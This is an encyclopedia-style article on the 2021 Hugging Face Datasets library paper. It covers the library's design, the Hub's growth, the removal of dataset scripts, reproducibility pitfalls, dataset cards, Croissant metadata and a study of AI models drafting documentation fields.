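# "Datasets: A Community Library for Natural Language Processing" (Lhoest, Jernite et al., 2021)

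## The 2021 paper and the growth of the library

*Datasets: A Community Library for Natural Language Processing* is a paper about an open-source Python package for loading, sharing and documenting datasets. Hugging Face, the AI company behind the package, is best known for its website where researchers and companies publish models and data. The paper appeared in November 2021 at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Of its 32 authors, Quentin Lhoest and Albert Villanova del Moral, the library's lead maintainers, are listed first, Yacine Jernite is third, and Thomas Wolf, who created the library, is last.

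"Datasets: A Community Library for Natural Language Processing" is a system demonstration paper, meaning that it describes working software. The demonstration session chairs, Heike Adel and Shuming Shi, accepted 42 of 130 valid submissions, according to their preface to the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Proceedings of System Demonstrations* (2021). The technology news site Analytics Drift reported that the paper won the conference's best demonstration paper award, a year after Hugging Face had won it for a paper on its Transformers library. The proceedings list no awards, so the claim rests on that report.

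### Datasets, the library and the Hub

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples used to train or test a model. For a question-answering system, one example might be a paragraph, a question about it and the right answer. Publishers usually divide a dataset into named portions called splits: one for training, one for checking progress during training (validation) and one for the final test. A benchmark is a dataset, or group of datasets, that many researchers score in the same way so that they can compare their systems. GLUE, a popular English benchmark, combines several tasks, each with its own measure of success. Metadata is information about a dataset, such as its language, size or licence.

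The Datasets library is code that runs on the user's own computer. The Hub is Hugging Face's website, where people store, search for and describe datasets and models. People can download files from the Hub without installing the library. In 2021, the Hub's dataset pages covered exactly the datasets that the library could load. The two have since become more distinct, and nearly all the later statistics describe the Hub rather than the library.

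### Aims and predecessors

By 2021 a typical NLP project used several datasets: a large text collection for pretraining a model, smaller labelled ones for adapting it to a task, and others for evaluation. Lhoest and colleagues name three difficulties that came with using more datasets. Datasets had different interfaces, so a researcher using ten of them might have to learn ten ways to load data. Two researchers using a dataset of the same name could not be sure they had the same version. People also made datasets in very different ways, by paying crowd workers, scraping websites or generating text by machine, and a user ought to know how a dataset was made before choosing it.

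Lhoest, Jernite and their colleagues also wanted the same code to work on datasets of any size. Their examples range from Climate Fever, with about 1,000 data points, to PubMed, with about 79 billion.

"Datasets: A Community Library for Natural Language Processing" describes a library that fetches any dataset in its catalogue with one line of code, as a table in a standard format with a version and a citation. Volunteers do much of the work. For each dataset, a contributor writes a builder script that converts the original files into that table, and fills in a documentation page called the dataset card.

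Collections of language data are much older than the Datasets library. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) stores and distributes text and speech corpora, and also supports annotation work. The Datasets library produces no annotations, and in 2021 it mostly left the original files on their authors' servers. NLTK, a long-established Python toolkit for language processing, made a set of core datasets easy to download. Lhoest and colleagues aimed instead to cover what they call the long tail, the many datasets for less common tasks and languages.

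The project most similar to Datasets is TensorFlow Datasets, a collection built around the TensorFlow machine-learning framework. The Hugging Face project began as a fork of it, meaning that the developers copied its code and then developed the copy separately. They made their version independent of any modelling framework, so the same table can be used in TensorFlow, PyTorch or ordinary data-analysis tools. They also added data types for language, such as paired translations, and gave community management and documentation a higher priority than the earlier projects had.

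### The library in 2021

After a year of development, the library had more than 650 datasets and more than 250 contributors, according to the paper's abstract. The body of the paper lists a total of 681 datasets. Many of the contributions came from a public hackathon in which volunteers wrote builder scripts for datasets the library lacked. Lhoest and colleagues credit the event with 485 commits (recorded changes to the code) and 285 contributors.

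The paper has no figure for the number of people using the library. It has relative download numbers, in which popular English benchmarks such as GLUE and SQuAD lead, partly because teachers and tutorial writers use them as examples. Better evidence of use comes from three projects that other groups built on the library:

- EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, used it to fetch the data for its LM Evaluation Harness, a program that tests a model on nearly 100 tasks.
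- The organisers of the first GEM workshop, on evaluating generated text, used it to distribute the 12 datasets of their shared task, in which competing teams work on the same data. The inputs ranged from tables to graphs of meaning.
- The developers of Robustness Gym, a toolkit for finding the inputs on which a language model fails, relied on the library's common format to run many kinds of test through one interface.

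All three needed many datasets at once, which is when a common interface saves the most work. The library's own authors chose these examples, so the examples show what the library made possible but not how common such use was.

### From hundreds of datasets to a million

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) counted 24,065 dataset repositories on the Hub as of 16 March 2023, uploaded by 7,811 accounts. A repository is the folder of files that makes up one entry on the Hub. They measured growth of 3.97% a week, which doubles the total every 18 weeks. To check this rate, they counted again on 23 May and found 35,973 repositories, slightly more than it predicted.

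The pace did not last. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, found 570,802 datasets on 1 December 2025. That is 23.7 times the March 2023 total, after 991 days. If growth is exponential, the doubling time is the elapsed time multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the logarithm of the growth factor:

991 × ln 2 / ln 23.7 ≈ 217 days, or about seven months.

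If the total had kept doubling every 18 weeks, the Hub would have held about 5.6 million datasets by then, ten times the actual number.

Hugging Face reached one million datasets around 12 May 2026, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). From December to May, the number of datasets was therefore doubling about every 200 days, slightly faster than the average since 2023. Hugging Face's own counter showed 1,059,710 datasets in mid-June.

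| Date | Datasets | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 681 | Lhoest and colleagues |
| 16 March 2023 | 24,065 | Yang and colleagues |
| 23 May 2023 | 35,973 | Yang and colleagues |
| 1 December 2025 | 570,802 | Wilson and colleagues |
| 12 May 2026 | about 1,000,000 | AI World |
| mid-June 2026 | 1,059,710 | Hugging Face |

The newest figure is 1 million datasets, from Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). At the previous winter's pace, the total would have been close to 2 million by the end of November, which is unlikely to be rounded down to 1 million. Growth has probably slowed, but the figure is too rough to show by how much.

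The first row of the table is not comparable to the others. In 2021, contributors added a dataset to the catalogue by writing a builder script for it and adding tags and a card. The later counts include anything uploaded publicly to the Hub, even abandoned experiments and near-copies of other datasets. The more than thousandfold increase therefore does not measure the growth of the library's catalogue.

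The counts also do not track people very well. Hugging Face's staff left out mass uploads by a few accounts when they counted new scientific datasets for the autumn report. They also found that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026, including models and apps. The company's spring report (Hugging Face, 2026), which has Jernite among its four authors, gives 13 million users for 2025, but these are users of the whole site, and none of these figures is a count of people who use the Datasets library.

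The volume of data has grown faster than the number of datasets. Wilson and colleagues found that the number of monthly uploads rose more than tenfold from March 2022 to late 2025. The amount of data added each month rose nearly a thousandfold, from tens of terabytes to peaks above a petabyte.

### A few datasets get most of the downloads

Most of the million datasets see little use. Yang and colleagues found that in March 2023, 82 datasets, about a third of one percent of the total at the time, accounted for 80% of all downloads. Wilson and colleagues found that in December 2025, the top 1%, or 5,543 datasets, had 87.3% of all downloads since the Hub began counting and 81.7% of the downloads in November 2025.

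The two studies don't show whether downloads became more or less concentrated, because one looked at the top third of a percent of datasets and the other at the top one percent. The November figure is also a minimum. Wilson and colleagues ranked datasets by all-time downloads, so their top 1% could leave out a dataset that had only just become popular. Ranking by November's downloads would have given the top 1% at least as large a share.

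Download counts are also a loose measure of interest. According to Hugging Face's spring report, automated systems inflate the counts for small models because testing software downloads the same files repeatedly. The same could well be true of small, popular benchmarks.

### The rise of robotics data

The paper's title mentions only natural language, but by 2021 the library's developers had already added data types for images, video and sound. Since then, the fastest growth has been in robotics. Hugging Face's spring report counts 1,145 robotics datasets in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, which made robotics the largest category on the Hub, ahead of text generation with about 5,000. The robotics datasets contain recordings of robots at work, such as arm movements, camera images and sensor readings, that other robots can learn from.

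The autumn report puts robotics second, behind text generation, even though the number of robotics datasets had grown 15-fold in a year. The two rankings may use different measures. The spring report ranks categories by number of datasets, while 杨 (2026), in *Hugging Face 开源生态报告：机器人数据集热度跃居第二*, describes the autumn ranking as one of popularity. The two most downloaded robotics datasets, from the Chinese company AgiBot and Peking University, each had more than 900,000 downloads in 30 days.

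Rankings by category need some caution because they depend on labels that uploaders choose to add. Wilson and colleagues found a task label on only 12.9% of datasets, or roughly 70,000. Robotics is the largest group among these, but the purpose of the other 87% is much less clear.

### Languages

Lhoest and colleagues hoped to serve many languages. They cite earlier work showing how hard it is to find good text in less-resourced languages by automatic filtering alone. The hackathon brought in people who spoke those languages and could choose and describe suitable datasets themselves. Lhoest and colleagues think this made it possible to add datasets more reliably in a wide range of languages.

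The Hub has grown far beyond that start in the number of languages it includes. Wilson and colleagues identified 7,934 distinct languages among the datasets that carry a language label. Coverage is thin, however, as about 96% of those languages appear only in multilingual datasets, usually in a handful of repositories. Only 306 languages have a monolingual dataset, and 97 of those have exactly one.

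By volume English dominates, and by more than its share of the web would predict. Wilson and colleagues compared each language's share of the data with its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and with its share of the world's speakers:

| Language group | Share of data on the Hub | Share of web pages | Share of speakers | Share of downloads, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
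| English only | 57.4% | 42.1% | 18.5% | 67.6% |
| Multilingual, with English | 29.8% | – | – | 20.1% |
| Japanese | 3.1% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Chinese | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Spanish | 0.2% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |

The table understates the smaller shares because the multilingual datasets also contain Spanish, Arabic and the other languages, and Wilson and colleagues did not divide that volume among languages. Measuring size in bytes also favours languages with the biggest web scrapes. A small dataset that a native speaker has carefully checked, the kind the hackathon was meant to attract, adds very little to its language's share.

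A larger uncertainty is that only about a tenth of all datasets have a language label, so the true language shares could be higher or lower. Among labelled datasets, downloads have shifted somewhat away from English-only datasets, which had 79.4% of all-time downloads but 67.6% of those in November 2025. Most of the difference went to multilingual datasets that include English, whose share was 11.8% over all time and 20.1% in that month.

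## Loading a dataset and keeping the result reproducible

Whatever its language or size, every dataset in the 2021 catalogue opened with the same command. The paper's example is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text that contains the answer:

```
dataset = load_dataset("boolq")
```

Lhoest and colleagues describe four stages in loading and using a dataset. The library fetches the original files and builds a table from them, gives each column a type, reads the table from disk as the user needs it, and applies the user's processing.

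### From the original files to a table

In 2021, the library used the name "boolq" to find a builder script. The library downloaded BoolQ's files from the server where its authors kept them, and the script converted them into rows. A dataset's original files might be in plain text, CSV or a custom format, and only the script had to handle that format.

In the finished table, each row is one example and each column has a fixed type. BoolQ has text columns for the question and the passage and a true-or-false column for the answer. Other types hold nested lists, paired translations, or arrays for images and sound. A category type stores each label as a number along with its name, so users can tell whether 1 means "positive" or "negative". Users can print the list of columns and types before they use the data.

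The library saves the table to disk in Apache Arrow format, an open standard that stores the values of each column together. It then memory-maps the file, which lets a program use the file as if it were all in memory, while the operating system reads in only the parts the program needs. A laptop can therefore work with a table much larger than its memory. Loading all of English Wikipedia takes only a few megabytes of memory, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets 🤝 Arrow*. Common tools such as NumPy, Pandas and PyTorch can also use Arrow data without copying it.

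Memory mapping applies to datasets loaded with `load_dataset`, while a table created from a Python dictionary stays in memory, according to an answer in the forum thread *Trying to figure out when is a dataset stored in memory?*. Memory mapping also works poorly over a network. In December 2025, a user with too little local disk space complained on Hugging Face's issue tracker about reading a mapped dataset from a remote server, and was advised against using memory mapping that way.

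Users process a dataset mostly with `map`, which applies any Python function to every row. They often use it for tokenization, which splits text into the units that a language model reads. `map` can process rows in batches and on several processors at once, and it saves the result as a new table. If the user later runs the same function on the same data, the library loads the saved table instead of repeating the work. It detects the repeat with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the previous state of the dataset and the function applied to it, so changing either one makes the library compute a new result.

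### Streaming

Some datasets are too large even for the disk. With the option `streaming=True`, the library builds no table and passes rows to the user's program as they arrive over the network. `map` still works, processing one batch at a time. Lhoest and colleagues report that streaming helped researchers train a large open language model across many separate machines. Since version 4.0, released in 2025, a program can also stream selected frames of a video without downloading the rest.

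Users who stream a dataset cannot jump to an arbitrary row, which makes it hard to shuffle the data. Training usually needs examples in random order. The library approximates a full shuffle by filling a buffer, by default with 1,000 rows, and drawing from it at random. Rows that are far apart in the source may never be in the buffer at the same time.

The library's developers showed the weakness by shuffling a dataset of 123,456,789 numbered rows split into 1,024 pieces. The first ten rows were all numbered between 6,148,849 and 6,149,622. In version 5.0 (June 2026), they changed the default so that the buffer draws on up to ten pieces at once. The first ten rows in the same test then ranged from 482,299 to 112,003,312.

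This is better for training, but the same code, data and random seed (the number that fixes a random order) now produce a different order than they did under version 4, unless the user switches the new method off. Interrupting a run can also change the result, because a program that resumes from a checkpoint loses whatever was in the shuffle buffer, according to a December 2025 reply on the issue tracker.

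### What the common interface made possible

The three outside projects in the 2021 paper each used the common table differently. Lhoest and colleagues describe EleutherAI's evaluation harness as testing on a scale that a single researcher might not be able to set up. The 12 GEM datasets covered 20 languages and had training sets of 5,000 to 500,000 examples, yet competitors could load them all with a single line of code.

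Robustness Gym gained most from the shared format. Its developers, who worked independently of Hugging Face, wanted to test models on selected groups of examples, altered examples, special test sets and inputs designed to fool the model. Running these four kinds of test on 100 datasets could require up to 400 pieces of connecting code if every dataset had its own format, but with a common format, 100 builder scripts and four test programs are enough.

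Reproducing a score also requires the same scoring method, so the 2021 library included versioned metrics. In 2022 Hugging Face moved them to a separate package, Evaluate, and someone repeating an old evaluation may now have to match the versions of both packages.

The common format also made it easy to build a data viewer, a web page where anyone could browse the rows of every dataset in the catalogue.

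### Data on other people's servers

The 2021 library stored its own copy of a dataset only in exceptional cases, such as Wikipedia, where preparing the data took a lot of computing. Otherwise the files stayed with their authors, who kept control of their work. Lhoest and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a dataset therefore became unavailable if its author removed it. Users later lost access to ELI5, a set of questions and answers from Reddit, when its source became inaccessible.

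A less obvious problem was that the script and the data could change separately. The 2022 edition of Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* defines the `revision` option as the version of the dataset's script. For datasets in the project's own code repository, such as SQuAD, the default was the script included with the user's installed copy of the library. For datasets published by users, it was the newest script. Neither default prevented the files on the dataset author's server from changing. The library could detect a changed file using checksums, which are codes calculated from a file's contents, but it could not recover the old file. The paper's goal was to assure users that they all had the same version, but this design could at best warn them when they did not.

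Hugging Face gradually moved its datasets to the Hub. From 2022, short names such as "squad" pointed to repositories there, and Hugging Face's 2023 documentation describes loading data files from a repository without a script. When the data files are in the repository, a single revision identifies the data itself.

Central storage did not end the risk of losing a dataset. In the project's current description, *datasets 5.2.0* (2026), Hugging Face still invites owners who do not want their dataset on the Hub to get in touch. Users also depend more on one company's systems. In November 2025 a user reported that some files of FineWeb-HQ, a large collection of web text, would not load. Hugging Face's staff found an error from moving the repository to a new storage system and repaired it within about a month.

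### Other people's code on the user's computer

A builder script was an ordinary Python program, so it could do anything the user's own programs could, including reading private files or sending them over the internet. At first, contributors submitted their scripts to the project's repository, where maintainers could check them. Later, people could publish datasets with their own scripts directly on the Hub, and anyone who loaded one of these datasets by name ran a stranger's program.

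In June 2024, with version 2.20, Hugging Face began requiring users to set `trust_remote_code=True` before the library would run a dataset's script. Users therefore knew that loading the dataset would run code, but they still had to read the script to know whether to trust it.

Consent could not protect the data viewer, which had to load datasets on Hugging Face's own servers to display them. Some people abused this, and the company switched off the viewer for all datasets with scripts. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the company described the measure as temporary while staff looked for a lasting solution. It advised uploaders to remove their scripts and use a format such as CSV or Parquet.

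Parquet is a compressed file format for tables that records the name and type of each column. A Parquet file contains only data, so the library can read it with its own code. Hugging Face provided a command, `convert_to_parquet`, to convert script-based datasets. The command also tried to save the old script on a separate branch, a parallel version of the repository. A June 2024 bug fix, listed in Hugging Face's *Releases*, stopped the command from failing for users without permission to create that branch.

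Version 4.0, released on 9 July 2025, removed support for scripts and the consent option, so even users who had read and trusted a script could no longer load it in the usual way. According to another forum thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, people who write a builder for their own data can still run it by calling it directly.

### What stopped working

Lhoest and colleagues praised shared tasks for staying in use for so long, citing CoNLL-2000, which researchers were still using more than 20 years after its release. They offered the library as a reproducible way to host and maintain such tasks. CoNLL-2003, from the same series, tests whether a system can find the names of people, places and organisations in text. It was 22 years old when version 4.0 of the library came out and `load_dataset("conll2003")` began to fail. A user who had learned to load the dataset this way posted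 the error "Dataset scripts are no longer supported, but found conll2003.py" in *Cannot load Conll2003*. The dataset itself was fine, but its much newer loading code no longer worked.

The reply suggested that the user either load a converted copy that Quentin Lhoest had published as "lhoestq/conll2003" or go back to version 3.6 or earlier of the library. The converted copy worked, but anyone who uses it has to change the dataset name in existing code and trust that the copy matches the original.

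Using an older version of the library keeps the original name and script but has more serious drawbacks. Users miss later improvements and run contributed code again. They may also have to install an older version of `huggingface_hub`, the package that communicates with the website, and that version may be incompatible with other software on the same computer. If the script fetches its data from an outside server that no longer exists, loading will still fail.

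Newer benchmarks broke too, including GAIA, a set of questions for testing AI assistants. Its questions come with attached files of many kinds, which were handled by a script that could treat each kind however its author liked. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that the new version had made GAIA unusable. GAIA's maintainer had no time to convert it and asked for help, and a volunteer produced a Parquet version. The volunteer knew of no way to make one column load PDFs, images and spreadsheets automatically, and suggested keeping a column of file locations so that users could open the attachments themselves.

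Conversion also needs the owner's cooperation. In September 2025, a user who could not load BigPatent, a dataset of patents, asked on Hugging Face's issue tracker for a Parquet version. The reply was that the dataset's owner, Northeastern University, still had to accept a conversion request. If an owner has moved on to other work, a dataset can stay broken for a long time, even if someone else has already done the conversion.

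The library now does some of the work that scripts used to do. Version 5.0 can read files in the CoNLL formats directly, which helps anyone who still has the original files. Because the code for these formats is now part of the library, maintainers can review it once for all datasets that use them.

Removing scripts was probably the right decision for security, and it helps reproducibility wherever the data has moved to the Hub. But it also broke users' old code through no fault of their own. Requiring the most used datasets to be converted earlier would have spared many users this problem.

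### Fixing a revision, and how it can fail

By default, `load_dataset` fetches the newest version of a dataset. Two people who run the same line a month apart can therefore get different data. Hugging Face asks users to prevent this by fixing the revision. In its present form, Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* allows three kinds of value:

- a branch name such as "main", which points to new data after every update
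- a tag, a name that the owner gives to one version and can later move
- a commit hash, a long code that identifies one exact state of the repository

Only the hash is safe for a published experiment. Shuffling changed in version 5.0, which is a reason to record the library version as well.

The library can load the wrong data even when the user specifies a revision by its hash. A user reported this problem in issue 7928 on 2 January 2026. When the library cannot find a dataset on the Hub, or the computer is offline, it looks for a copy on the user's disk and ignores the requested revision. According to a proposed fix in Hugging Face's *github issues*, a copy of the issue tracker, it loads the most recently changed version instead.

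If a researcher has loaded both the old and new versions of a benchmark and then requests the old one offline, the library may load the new one, and the researcher would publish the score under the wrong version. The library prints a message that it is using the latest cached version, and one commenter thought this clear enough to make the issue a feature request rather than a bug. But the program keeps running, and the message is easy to miss in the log of a long automated run.

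The fault was still there in mid-2026. Version 4.5, released on 14 January, stops with an error if the requested revision does not exist, but a commenter pointed out that this fixes only the case of invalid revisions. On 26 April a contributor, Jatin Shihora, proposed a fix for the rest. The changelog for version 5.0, released in June, does not include it, and the issue was still open in July. Three more releases had followed by 9 November, and it is unclear whether any fixed the problem. Using a separate cache folder for each revision should avoid the fault, since the library would then have only one version to fall back on.

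## Documenting a dataset with tags and a dataset card

Researchers who fix the same revision of a dataset get the same rows, but they also need to know how the data was collected and whether it suits their purpose. To help with this, each dataset's page on the Hub in 2021 had structured tags, a dataset card and a list of models trained on the dataset. Contributors filled in the tags and the card by hand.

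Tags make datasets searchable. Lhoest and colleagues give the example of a search for question-answering datasets in Spanish, which returned seven results. A user would then read the seven cards to choose among them. A card can describe things that do not fit in a tag, such as the variety of Spanish, personal information in the text, and social biases that come from how the data was collected. It also gives details needed to train a model, such as the number of examples in each split, the file sizes and the meaning of each column.

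Lhoest and colleagues illustrate the system with ELI5, the dataset of Reddit questions and answers. The tags on its Hugging Face page list its language as English, its size as 100,000 to 1 million examples, and its licence as unknown. Other tags show that the curators used existing text rather than commissioning it, and added no annotations.

### Datasheets, data statements and infrastructure

The idea of the card came from earlier calls for better documentation. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, a standard document in which the makers of a dataset explain why and how they made it. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are specific to language data and focus on linguistic facts, such as who wrote or spoke the text.

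Ben Hutchinson and colleagues argued in 2021 that datasets are a kind of technical infrastructure and need documentation at every stage, from design to maintenance. Lhoest and colleagues apply this view to the Hub. People come to a dataset with a research question or product in mind, and they need to know which of its properties will help or hinder them.

Poor documentation also caused practical problems. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei et al., 2021) cites a survey of machine-learning projects in India, East and West Africa and the United States. In 20% of its 53 cases, insufficient documentation caused a chain of later difficulties. Teams lost time on incorrect data, and some had to abandon data that was no longer usable.

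Angelina McMillan-Major and Yacine Jernite co-wrote both this paper and the one on the Datasets library. With four colleagues, they designed the template for the Hub's dataset cards and a variant for the GEM workshop on generated text. They started from data statements and from model cards, which are similar documents for trained models.

### How the card template took shape

The designers began by working out who would depend on a card:

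- the organisation that runs the catalogue and sets the standard for documentation
- the people who submit datasets and write the cards
- the people who read the cards to decide whether a dataset suits them
- anyone else a dataset may affect, such as the people whose words are in it or who encounter a model trained on it

Language data can reveal a lot about the people who produced it. For example, an accent or a local phrase may show where someone grew up. These people may know nothing about machine learning, so the designers revised the dataset card template several times to make cards clearer and easier for them to navigate.

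The first version of the card had eight sections, covering the dataset's supported tasks, original purpose, languages, creators, data selection and processing, structure, limitations and licence. Under limitations, the contributor described social biases, as well as superficial patterns that a model could exploit to score well without doing the task. The designers reasoned that using a model that only appears to work might do as much harm as using a biased one.

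The card's designers wrote a trial version for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another, and sent it to SNLI's curators and the Hugging Face team. After receiving their comments, the designers merged the sections on people and processing into one section on how the dataset was made. This section opens with the curators' reasons for making the dataset, which give context for their later choices.

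The revision also added a heading for personal information, to protect the people in the data and help users comply with regulations. It changed "dataset creators" to "dataset curators" because the people who select text are often not the people who write it. It also expanded the limitations section to include possible effects on society, good and bad, and moved the technical description closer to the top. The designers wrote a guide with instructions for each section.

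The final template has five sections, shown here with the ELI5 card:

| Section | What the contributor describes | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Summary, links, a contact, supported tasks, languages | English questions and long answers from three Reddit forums, on general topics, science and history |
| Dataset structure | A sample row, the columns, the splits | 502,937 training questions in total, with their answers and the answers' scores |
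| Dataset creation | Reasons for making it, sources and authors of the text, annotation, personal information | Posts from 2012 to 2019, with user IDs removed but no other anonymisation |
| Considerations for using the data | Social impact, biases, other limitations | Sexism and harassment on parts of Reddit, a probable Western slant, answers that are only users' opinions |
| Additional information | Curators, licence, citation, contributors | Six curators, and a licence that depends on the unclear legal status of the source |

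Users can find some of this information by opening the data, but much of it is hard to work out that way. For example, ELI5's curators kept only questions that scored at least 2 and had at least one answer scoring at least 2. They also chose the questions whose titles least resembled any other title for the validation and test sets, to avoid duplicates across splits.

### Contributors without the answers

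ELI5 is a favourable example, because Jernite helped create the dataset and is the contact person on the card. McMillan-Major and colleagues recognised that contributors to the library were often not a dataset's original curators and might not have the information needed for its card, so they encouraged them to fill in as much as they could.

None of the GEM datasets had a card, so the organisers had to produce them, using the GEM version of the template. One card is for ASSET, a set of Wikipedia sentences with simpler versions written by 42 crowd workers. It gives the workers' qualifying test and countries of residence, then notes that the ASSET paper has no other details of their demographics or pay. The card's writer evidently had only the paper to work from. Such a note is still useful because it shows that someone looked for the missing details.

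The GEM organisers also added a heading for effects on underserved communities. If the only dataset in a language comes from university students in an experiment, a model trained on it may become widely used and may be mistaken for a model of the whole language. In a small community, readers could also identify individual speakers.

### Cards as living documents

To deal with gaps, the designers put the cards on GitHub, a site for shared code, where anyone in the community could add information or correct a section, which they couldn't do with a published paper. The template had "More Information Needed" under its headings to encourage people to fill in the sections later.

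Lhoest and colleagues had in mind that researchers may later find accidental patterns left by annotators that mislead models, standard splits that poorly test how well a model works in new settings, or social biases nobody had noticed. The card is a natural place to warn future users about these problems.

ELI5's Hugging Face builder script downloaded its posts from Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit. In spring 2023 Reddit changed the terms of access to its data and the source became unavailable, so Jernite added a different kind of warning, in red, to the top of the ELI5 card. In early 2024 the maintainer Albert Villanova del Moral proposed marking the dataset as defunct, according to the discussion list on Hugging Face.

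By September 2025 the ELI5 card had a banner stating that the data was no longer accessible. Even if Pushshift's files became available again, current versions of the library would not run the script. The card is still available and includes a sample question about why water at room temperature feels colder than air, so someone reading an old paper that used ELI5 can still find out what the dataset contained.

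McMillan-Major and colleagues named several risks in their own approach, including that users may make harmful decisions based on false information if nobody updates a card when the dataset changes. The ELI5 card stayed accurate on the most important point because one of the dataset's creators was still looking after it, and many datasets have no such person.

Requiring documentation may also make publishing harder for researchers with little experience or money. Some authors may describe a harm in the card to justify work that causes it, without doing anything to reduce it. Warning in a card that parts of Reddit are abusive doesn't remove any abuse from the data. The designers therefore describe documentation as a way to communicate choices, and "not a direct solution" to the harms of machine learning.

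### What the Hub fills in, and what people still write

People write dataset cards mostly in free text, which is hard for software to compare or check, and they have had many formats to choose from. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviews 59 academic works on dataset documentation tools and examines what might help or hinder the tools' adoption. Croissant, a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, puts a dataset's description into fields that programs can read. Three major dataset hosts, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, support it.

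The Hub now generates a Croissant file for any dataset in a format it supports. According to the 2026 hosting guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosts fill in only the "core" fields, which include the dataset's name, web address and licence, the location and type of its files, and the name and type of each column. Software can therefore produce much of the structural description that a volunteer had to write in 2021. Somebody still has to state the licence, because software cannot work it out from the data.

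NeurIPS first made Croissant files compulsory for its datasets track in 2025. For 2026 the track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, added a set of fields on responsible use. Authors have to fill these in themselves, with the help of an online editor:

- limitations, including uses the authors advise against
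- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- intended uses, with evidence that the data measures what it is supposed to measure
- possible effects on society
- whether the dataset contains synthetic data
- the datasets it derives from
- how people or software collected, cleaned and annotated the data

Most of these fields closely match headings or tags from 2021. The main addition is synthetic data, and the field on intended uses requires more than anything in the original card. The largest change is that leaving out the information may now be grounds for rejection at NeurIPS, whereas the Hub's contributors could leave a placeholder.

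Reviewers check that the answers are present, which is much easier than checking that they are complete or honest. Meeting the requirement also takes effort. In surveys after the 2025 track accepted its papers, 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly because of hosting limits and problems generating Croissant files. This is a milder form of the burden the card's designers worried about.

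### Can AI models write the rest?

Much of the missing information is already in the papers that introduce datasets. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could extract it. They collected 602 papers, mostly about datasets with many downloads on Hugging Face, and defined 30 fields for each, 10 core and 20 on responsible use. An AI model drafted the answers for every paper. At least three people then checked each answer for 102 of the papers, but nobody reviewed the answers for the other 500.

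On average, the papers document 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64%. The average is 72% for the papers that people had checked. Nearly all papers name and describe the dataset, and more than 90% discuss its uses and limitations. Fewer than a quarter state the data collection period or explain how missing values were handled.

These figures are for papers rather than dataset cards. The annotators counted a field as undocumented even if the answer was on the card. Popular datasets with a paper are also likely to have better documentation than the average upload to the Hub.

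Arda and colleagues then compared the answers of 24 systems with the human-checked ones for 88 papers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eleven of the systems answered everything in one pass over the paper, and the other 13 divided the work into steps. These are the best four and the weakest of the 11:

| Model | Core fields | Responsible-use fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.709 |
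| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 0.698 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.506 | 0.334 | 0.391 |

The core fields are mostly short facts that a model can copy from one place. The responsible-use fields often need a longer answer drawn from several parts of the paper, and 19 of the 24 systems scored lower on them. The core fields were scored strictly with fixed rules, while another AI model scored the longer answers and gave partial credit, so the two scores are not directly comparable. When that model disagreed with human markers, it was usually more lenient, so the real difference may be larger than the table shows.

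Dividing the work into several steps made the results worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 2.4% of the documented responsible-use fields when it read the whole paper and answered everything at once, but it missed between 10.9% and 14.8% in four more elaborate set-ups. Made-up content was a fairly small problem in the drafts that people checked. It accounted for 9.7% of the ratings that found a fault, while incomplete answers accounted for 43%.

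People also found some of the fields hard. They disagreed about how to judge long answers on preprocessing and annotation, and about whether a dataset's "publisher" is its host, the conference or the authors' institution. Clearer definitions would help both people and models.

Newer models will probably score higher, but they cannot extract information that a paper leaves out. In the human-checked papers, 35.6% of the responsible-use fields had no answer in the paper, compared with 11.9% of the core fields. For now, a model can produce a useful first draft, but someone who knows the dataset needs to correct and complete it.

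### Training data and the EU's public summary

Jernite has since argued that documentation of this kind is valuable but not enough for the huge collections used to train language models. In Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), Jernite wrote that a single document can convey only a limited amount about a collection of millions to trillions of texts. A better example was The Pile, a large text collection whose makers completed a separate datasheet for each major part. In a statement for a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee, published as Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, Jernite proposed that AI developers should, at a minimum, list the datasets they used, with sizes and purposes, and disclose where the data came from and under what conditions they obtained it.

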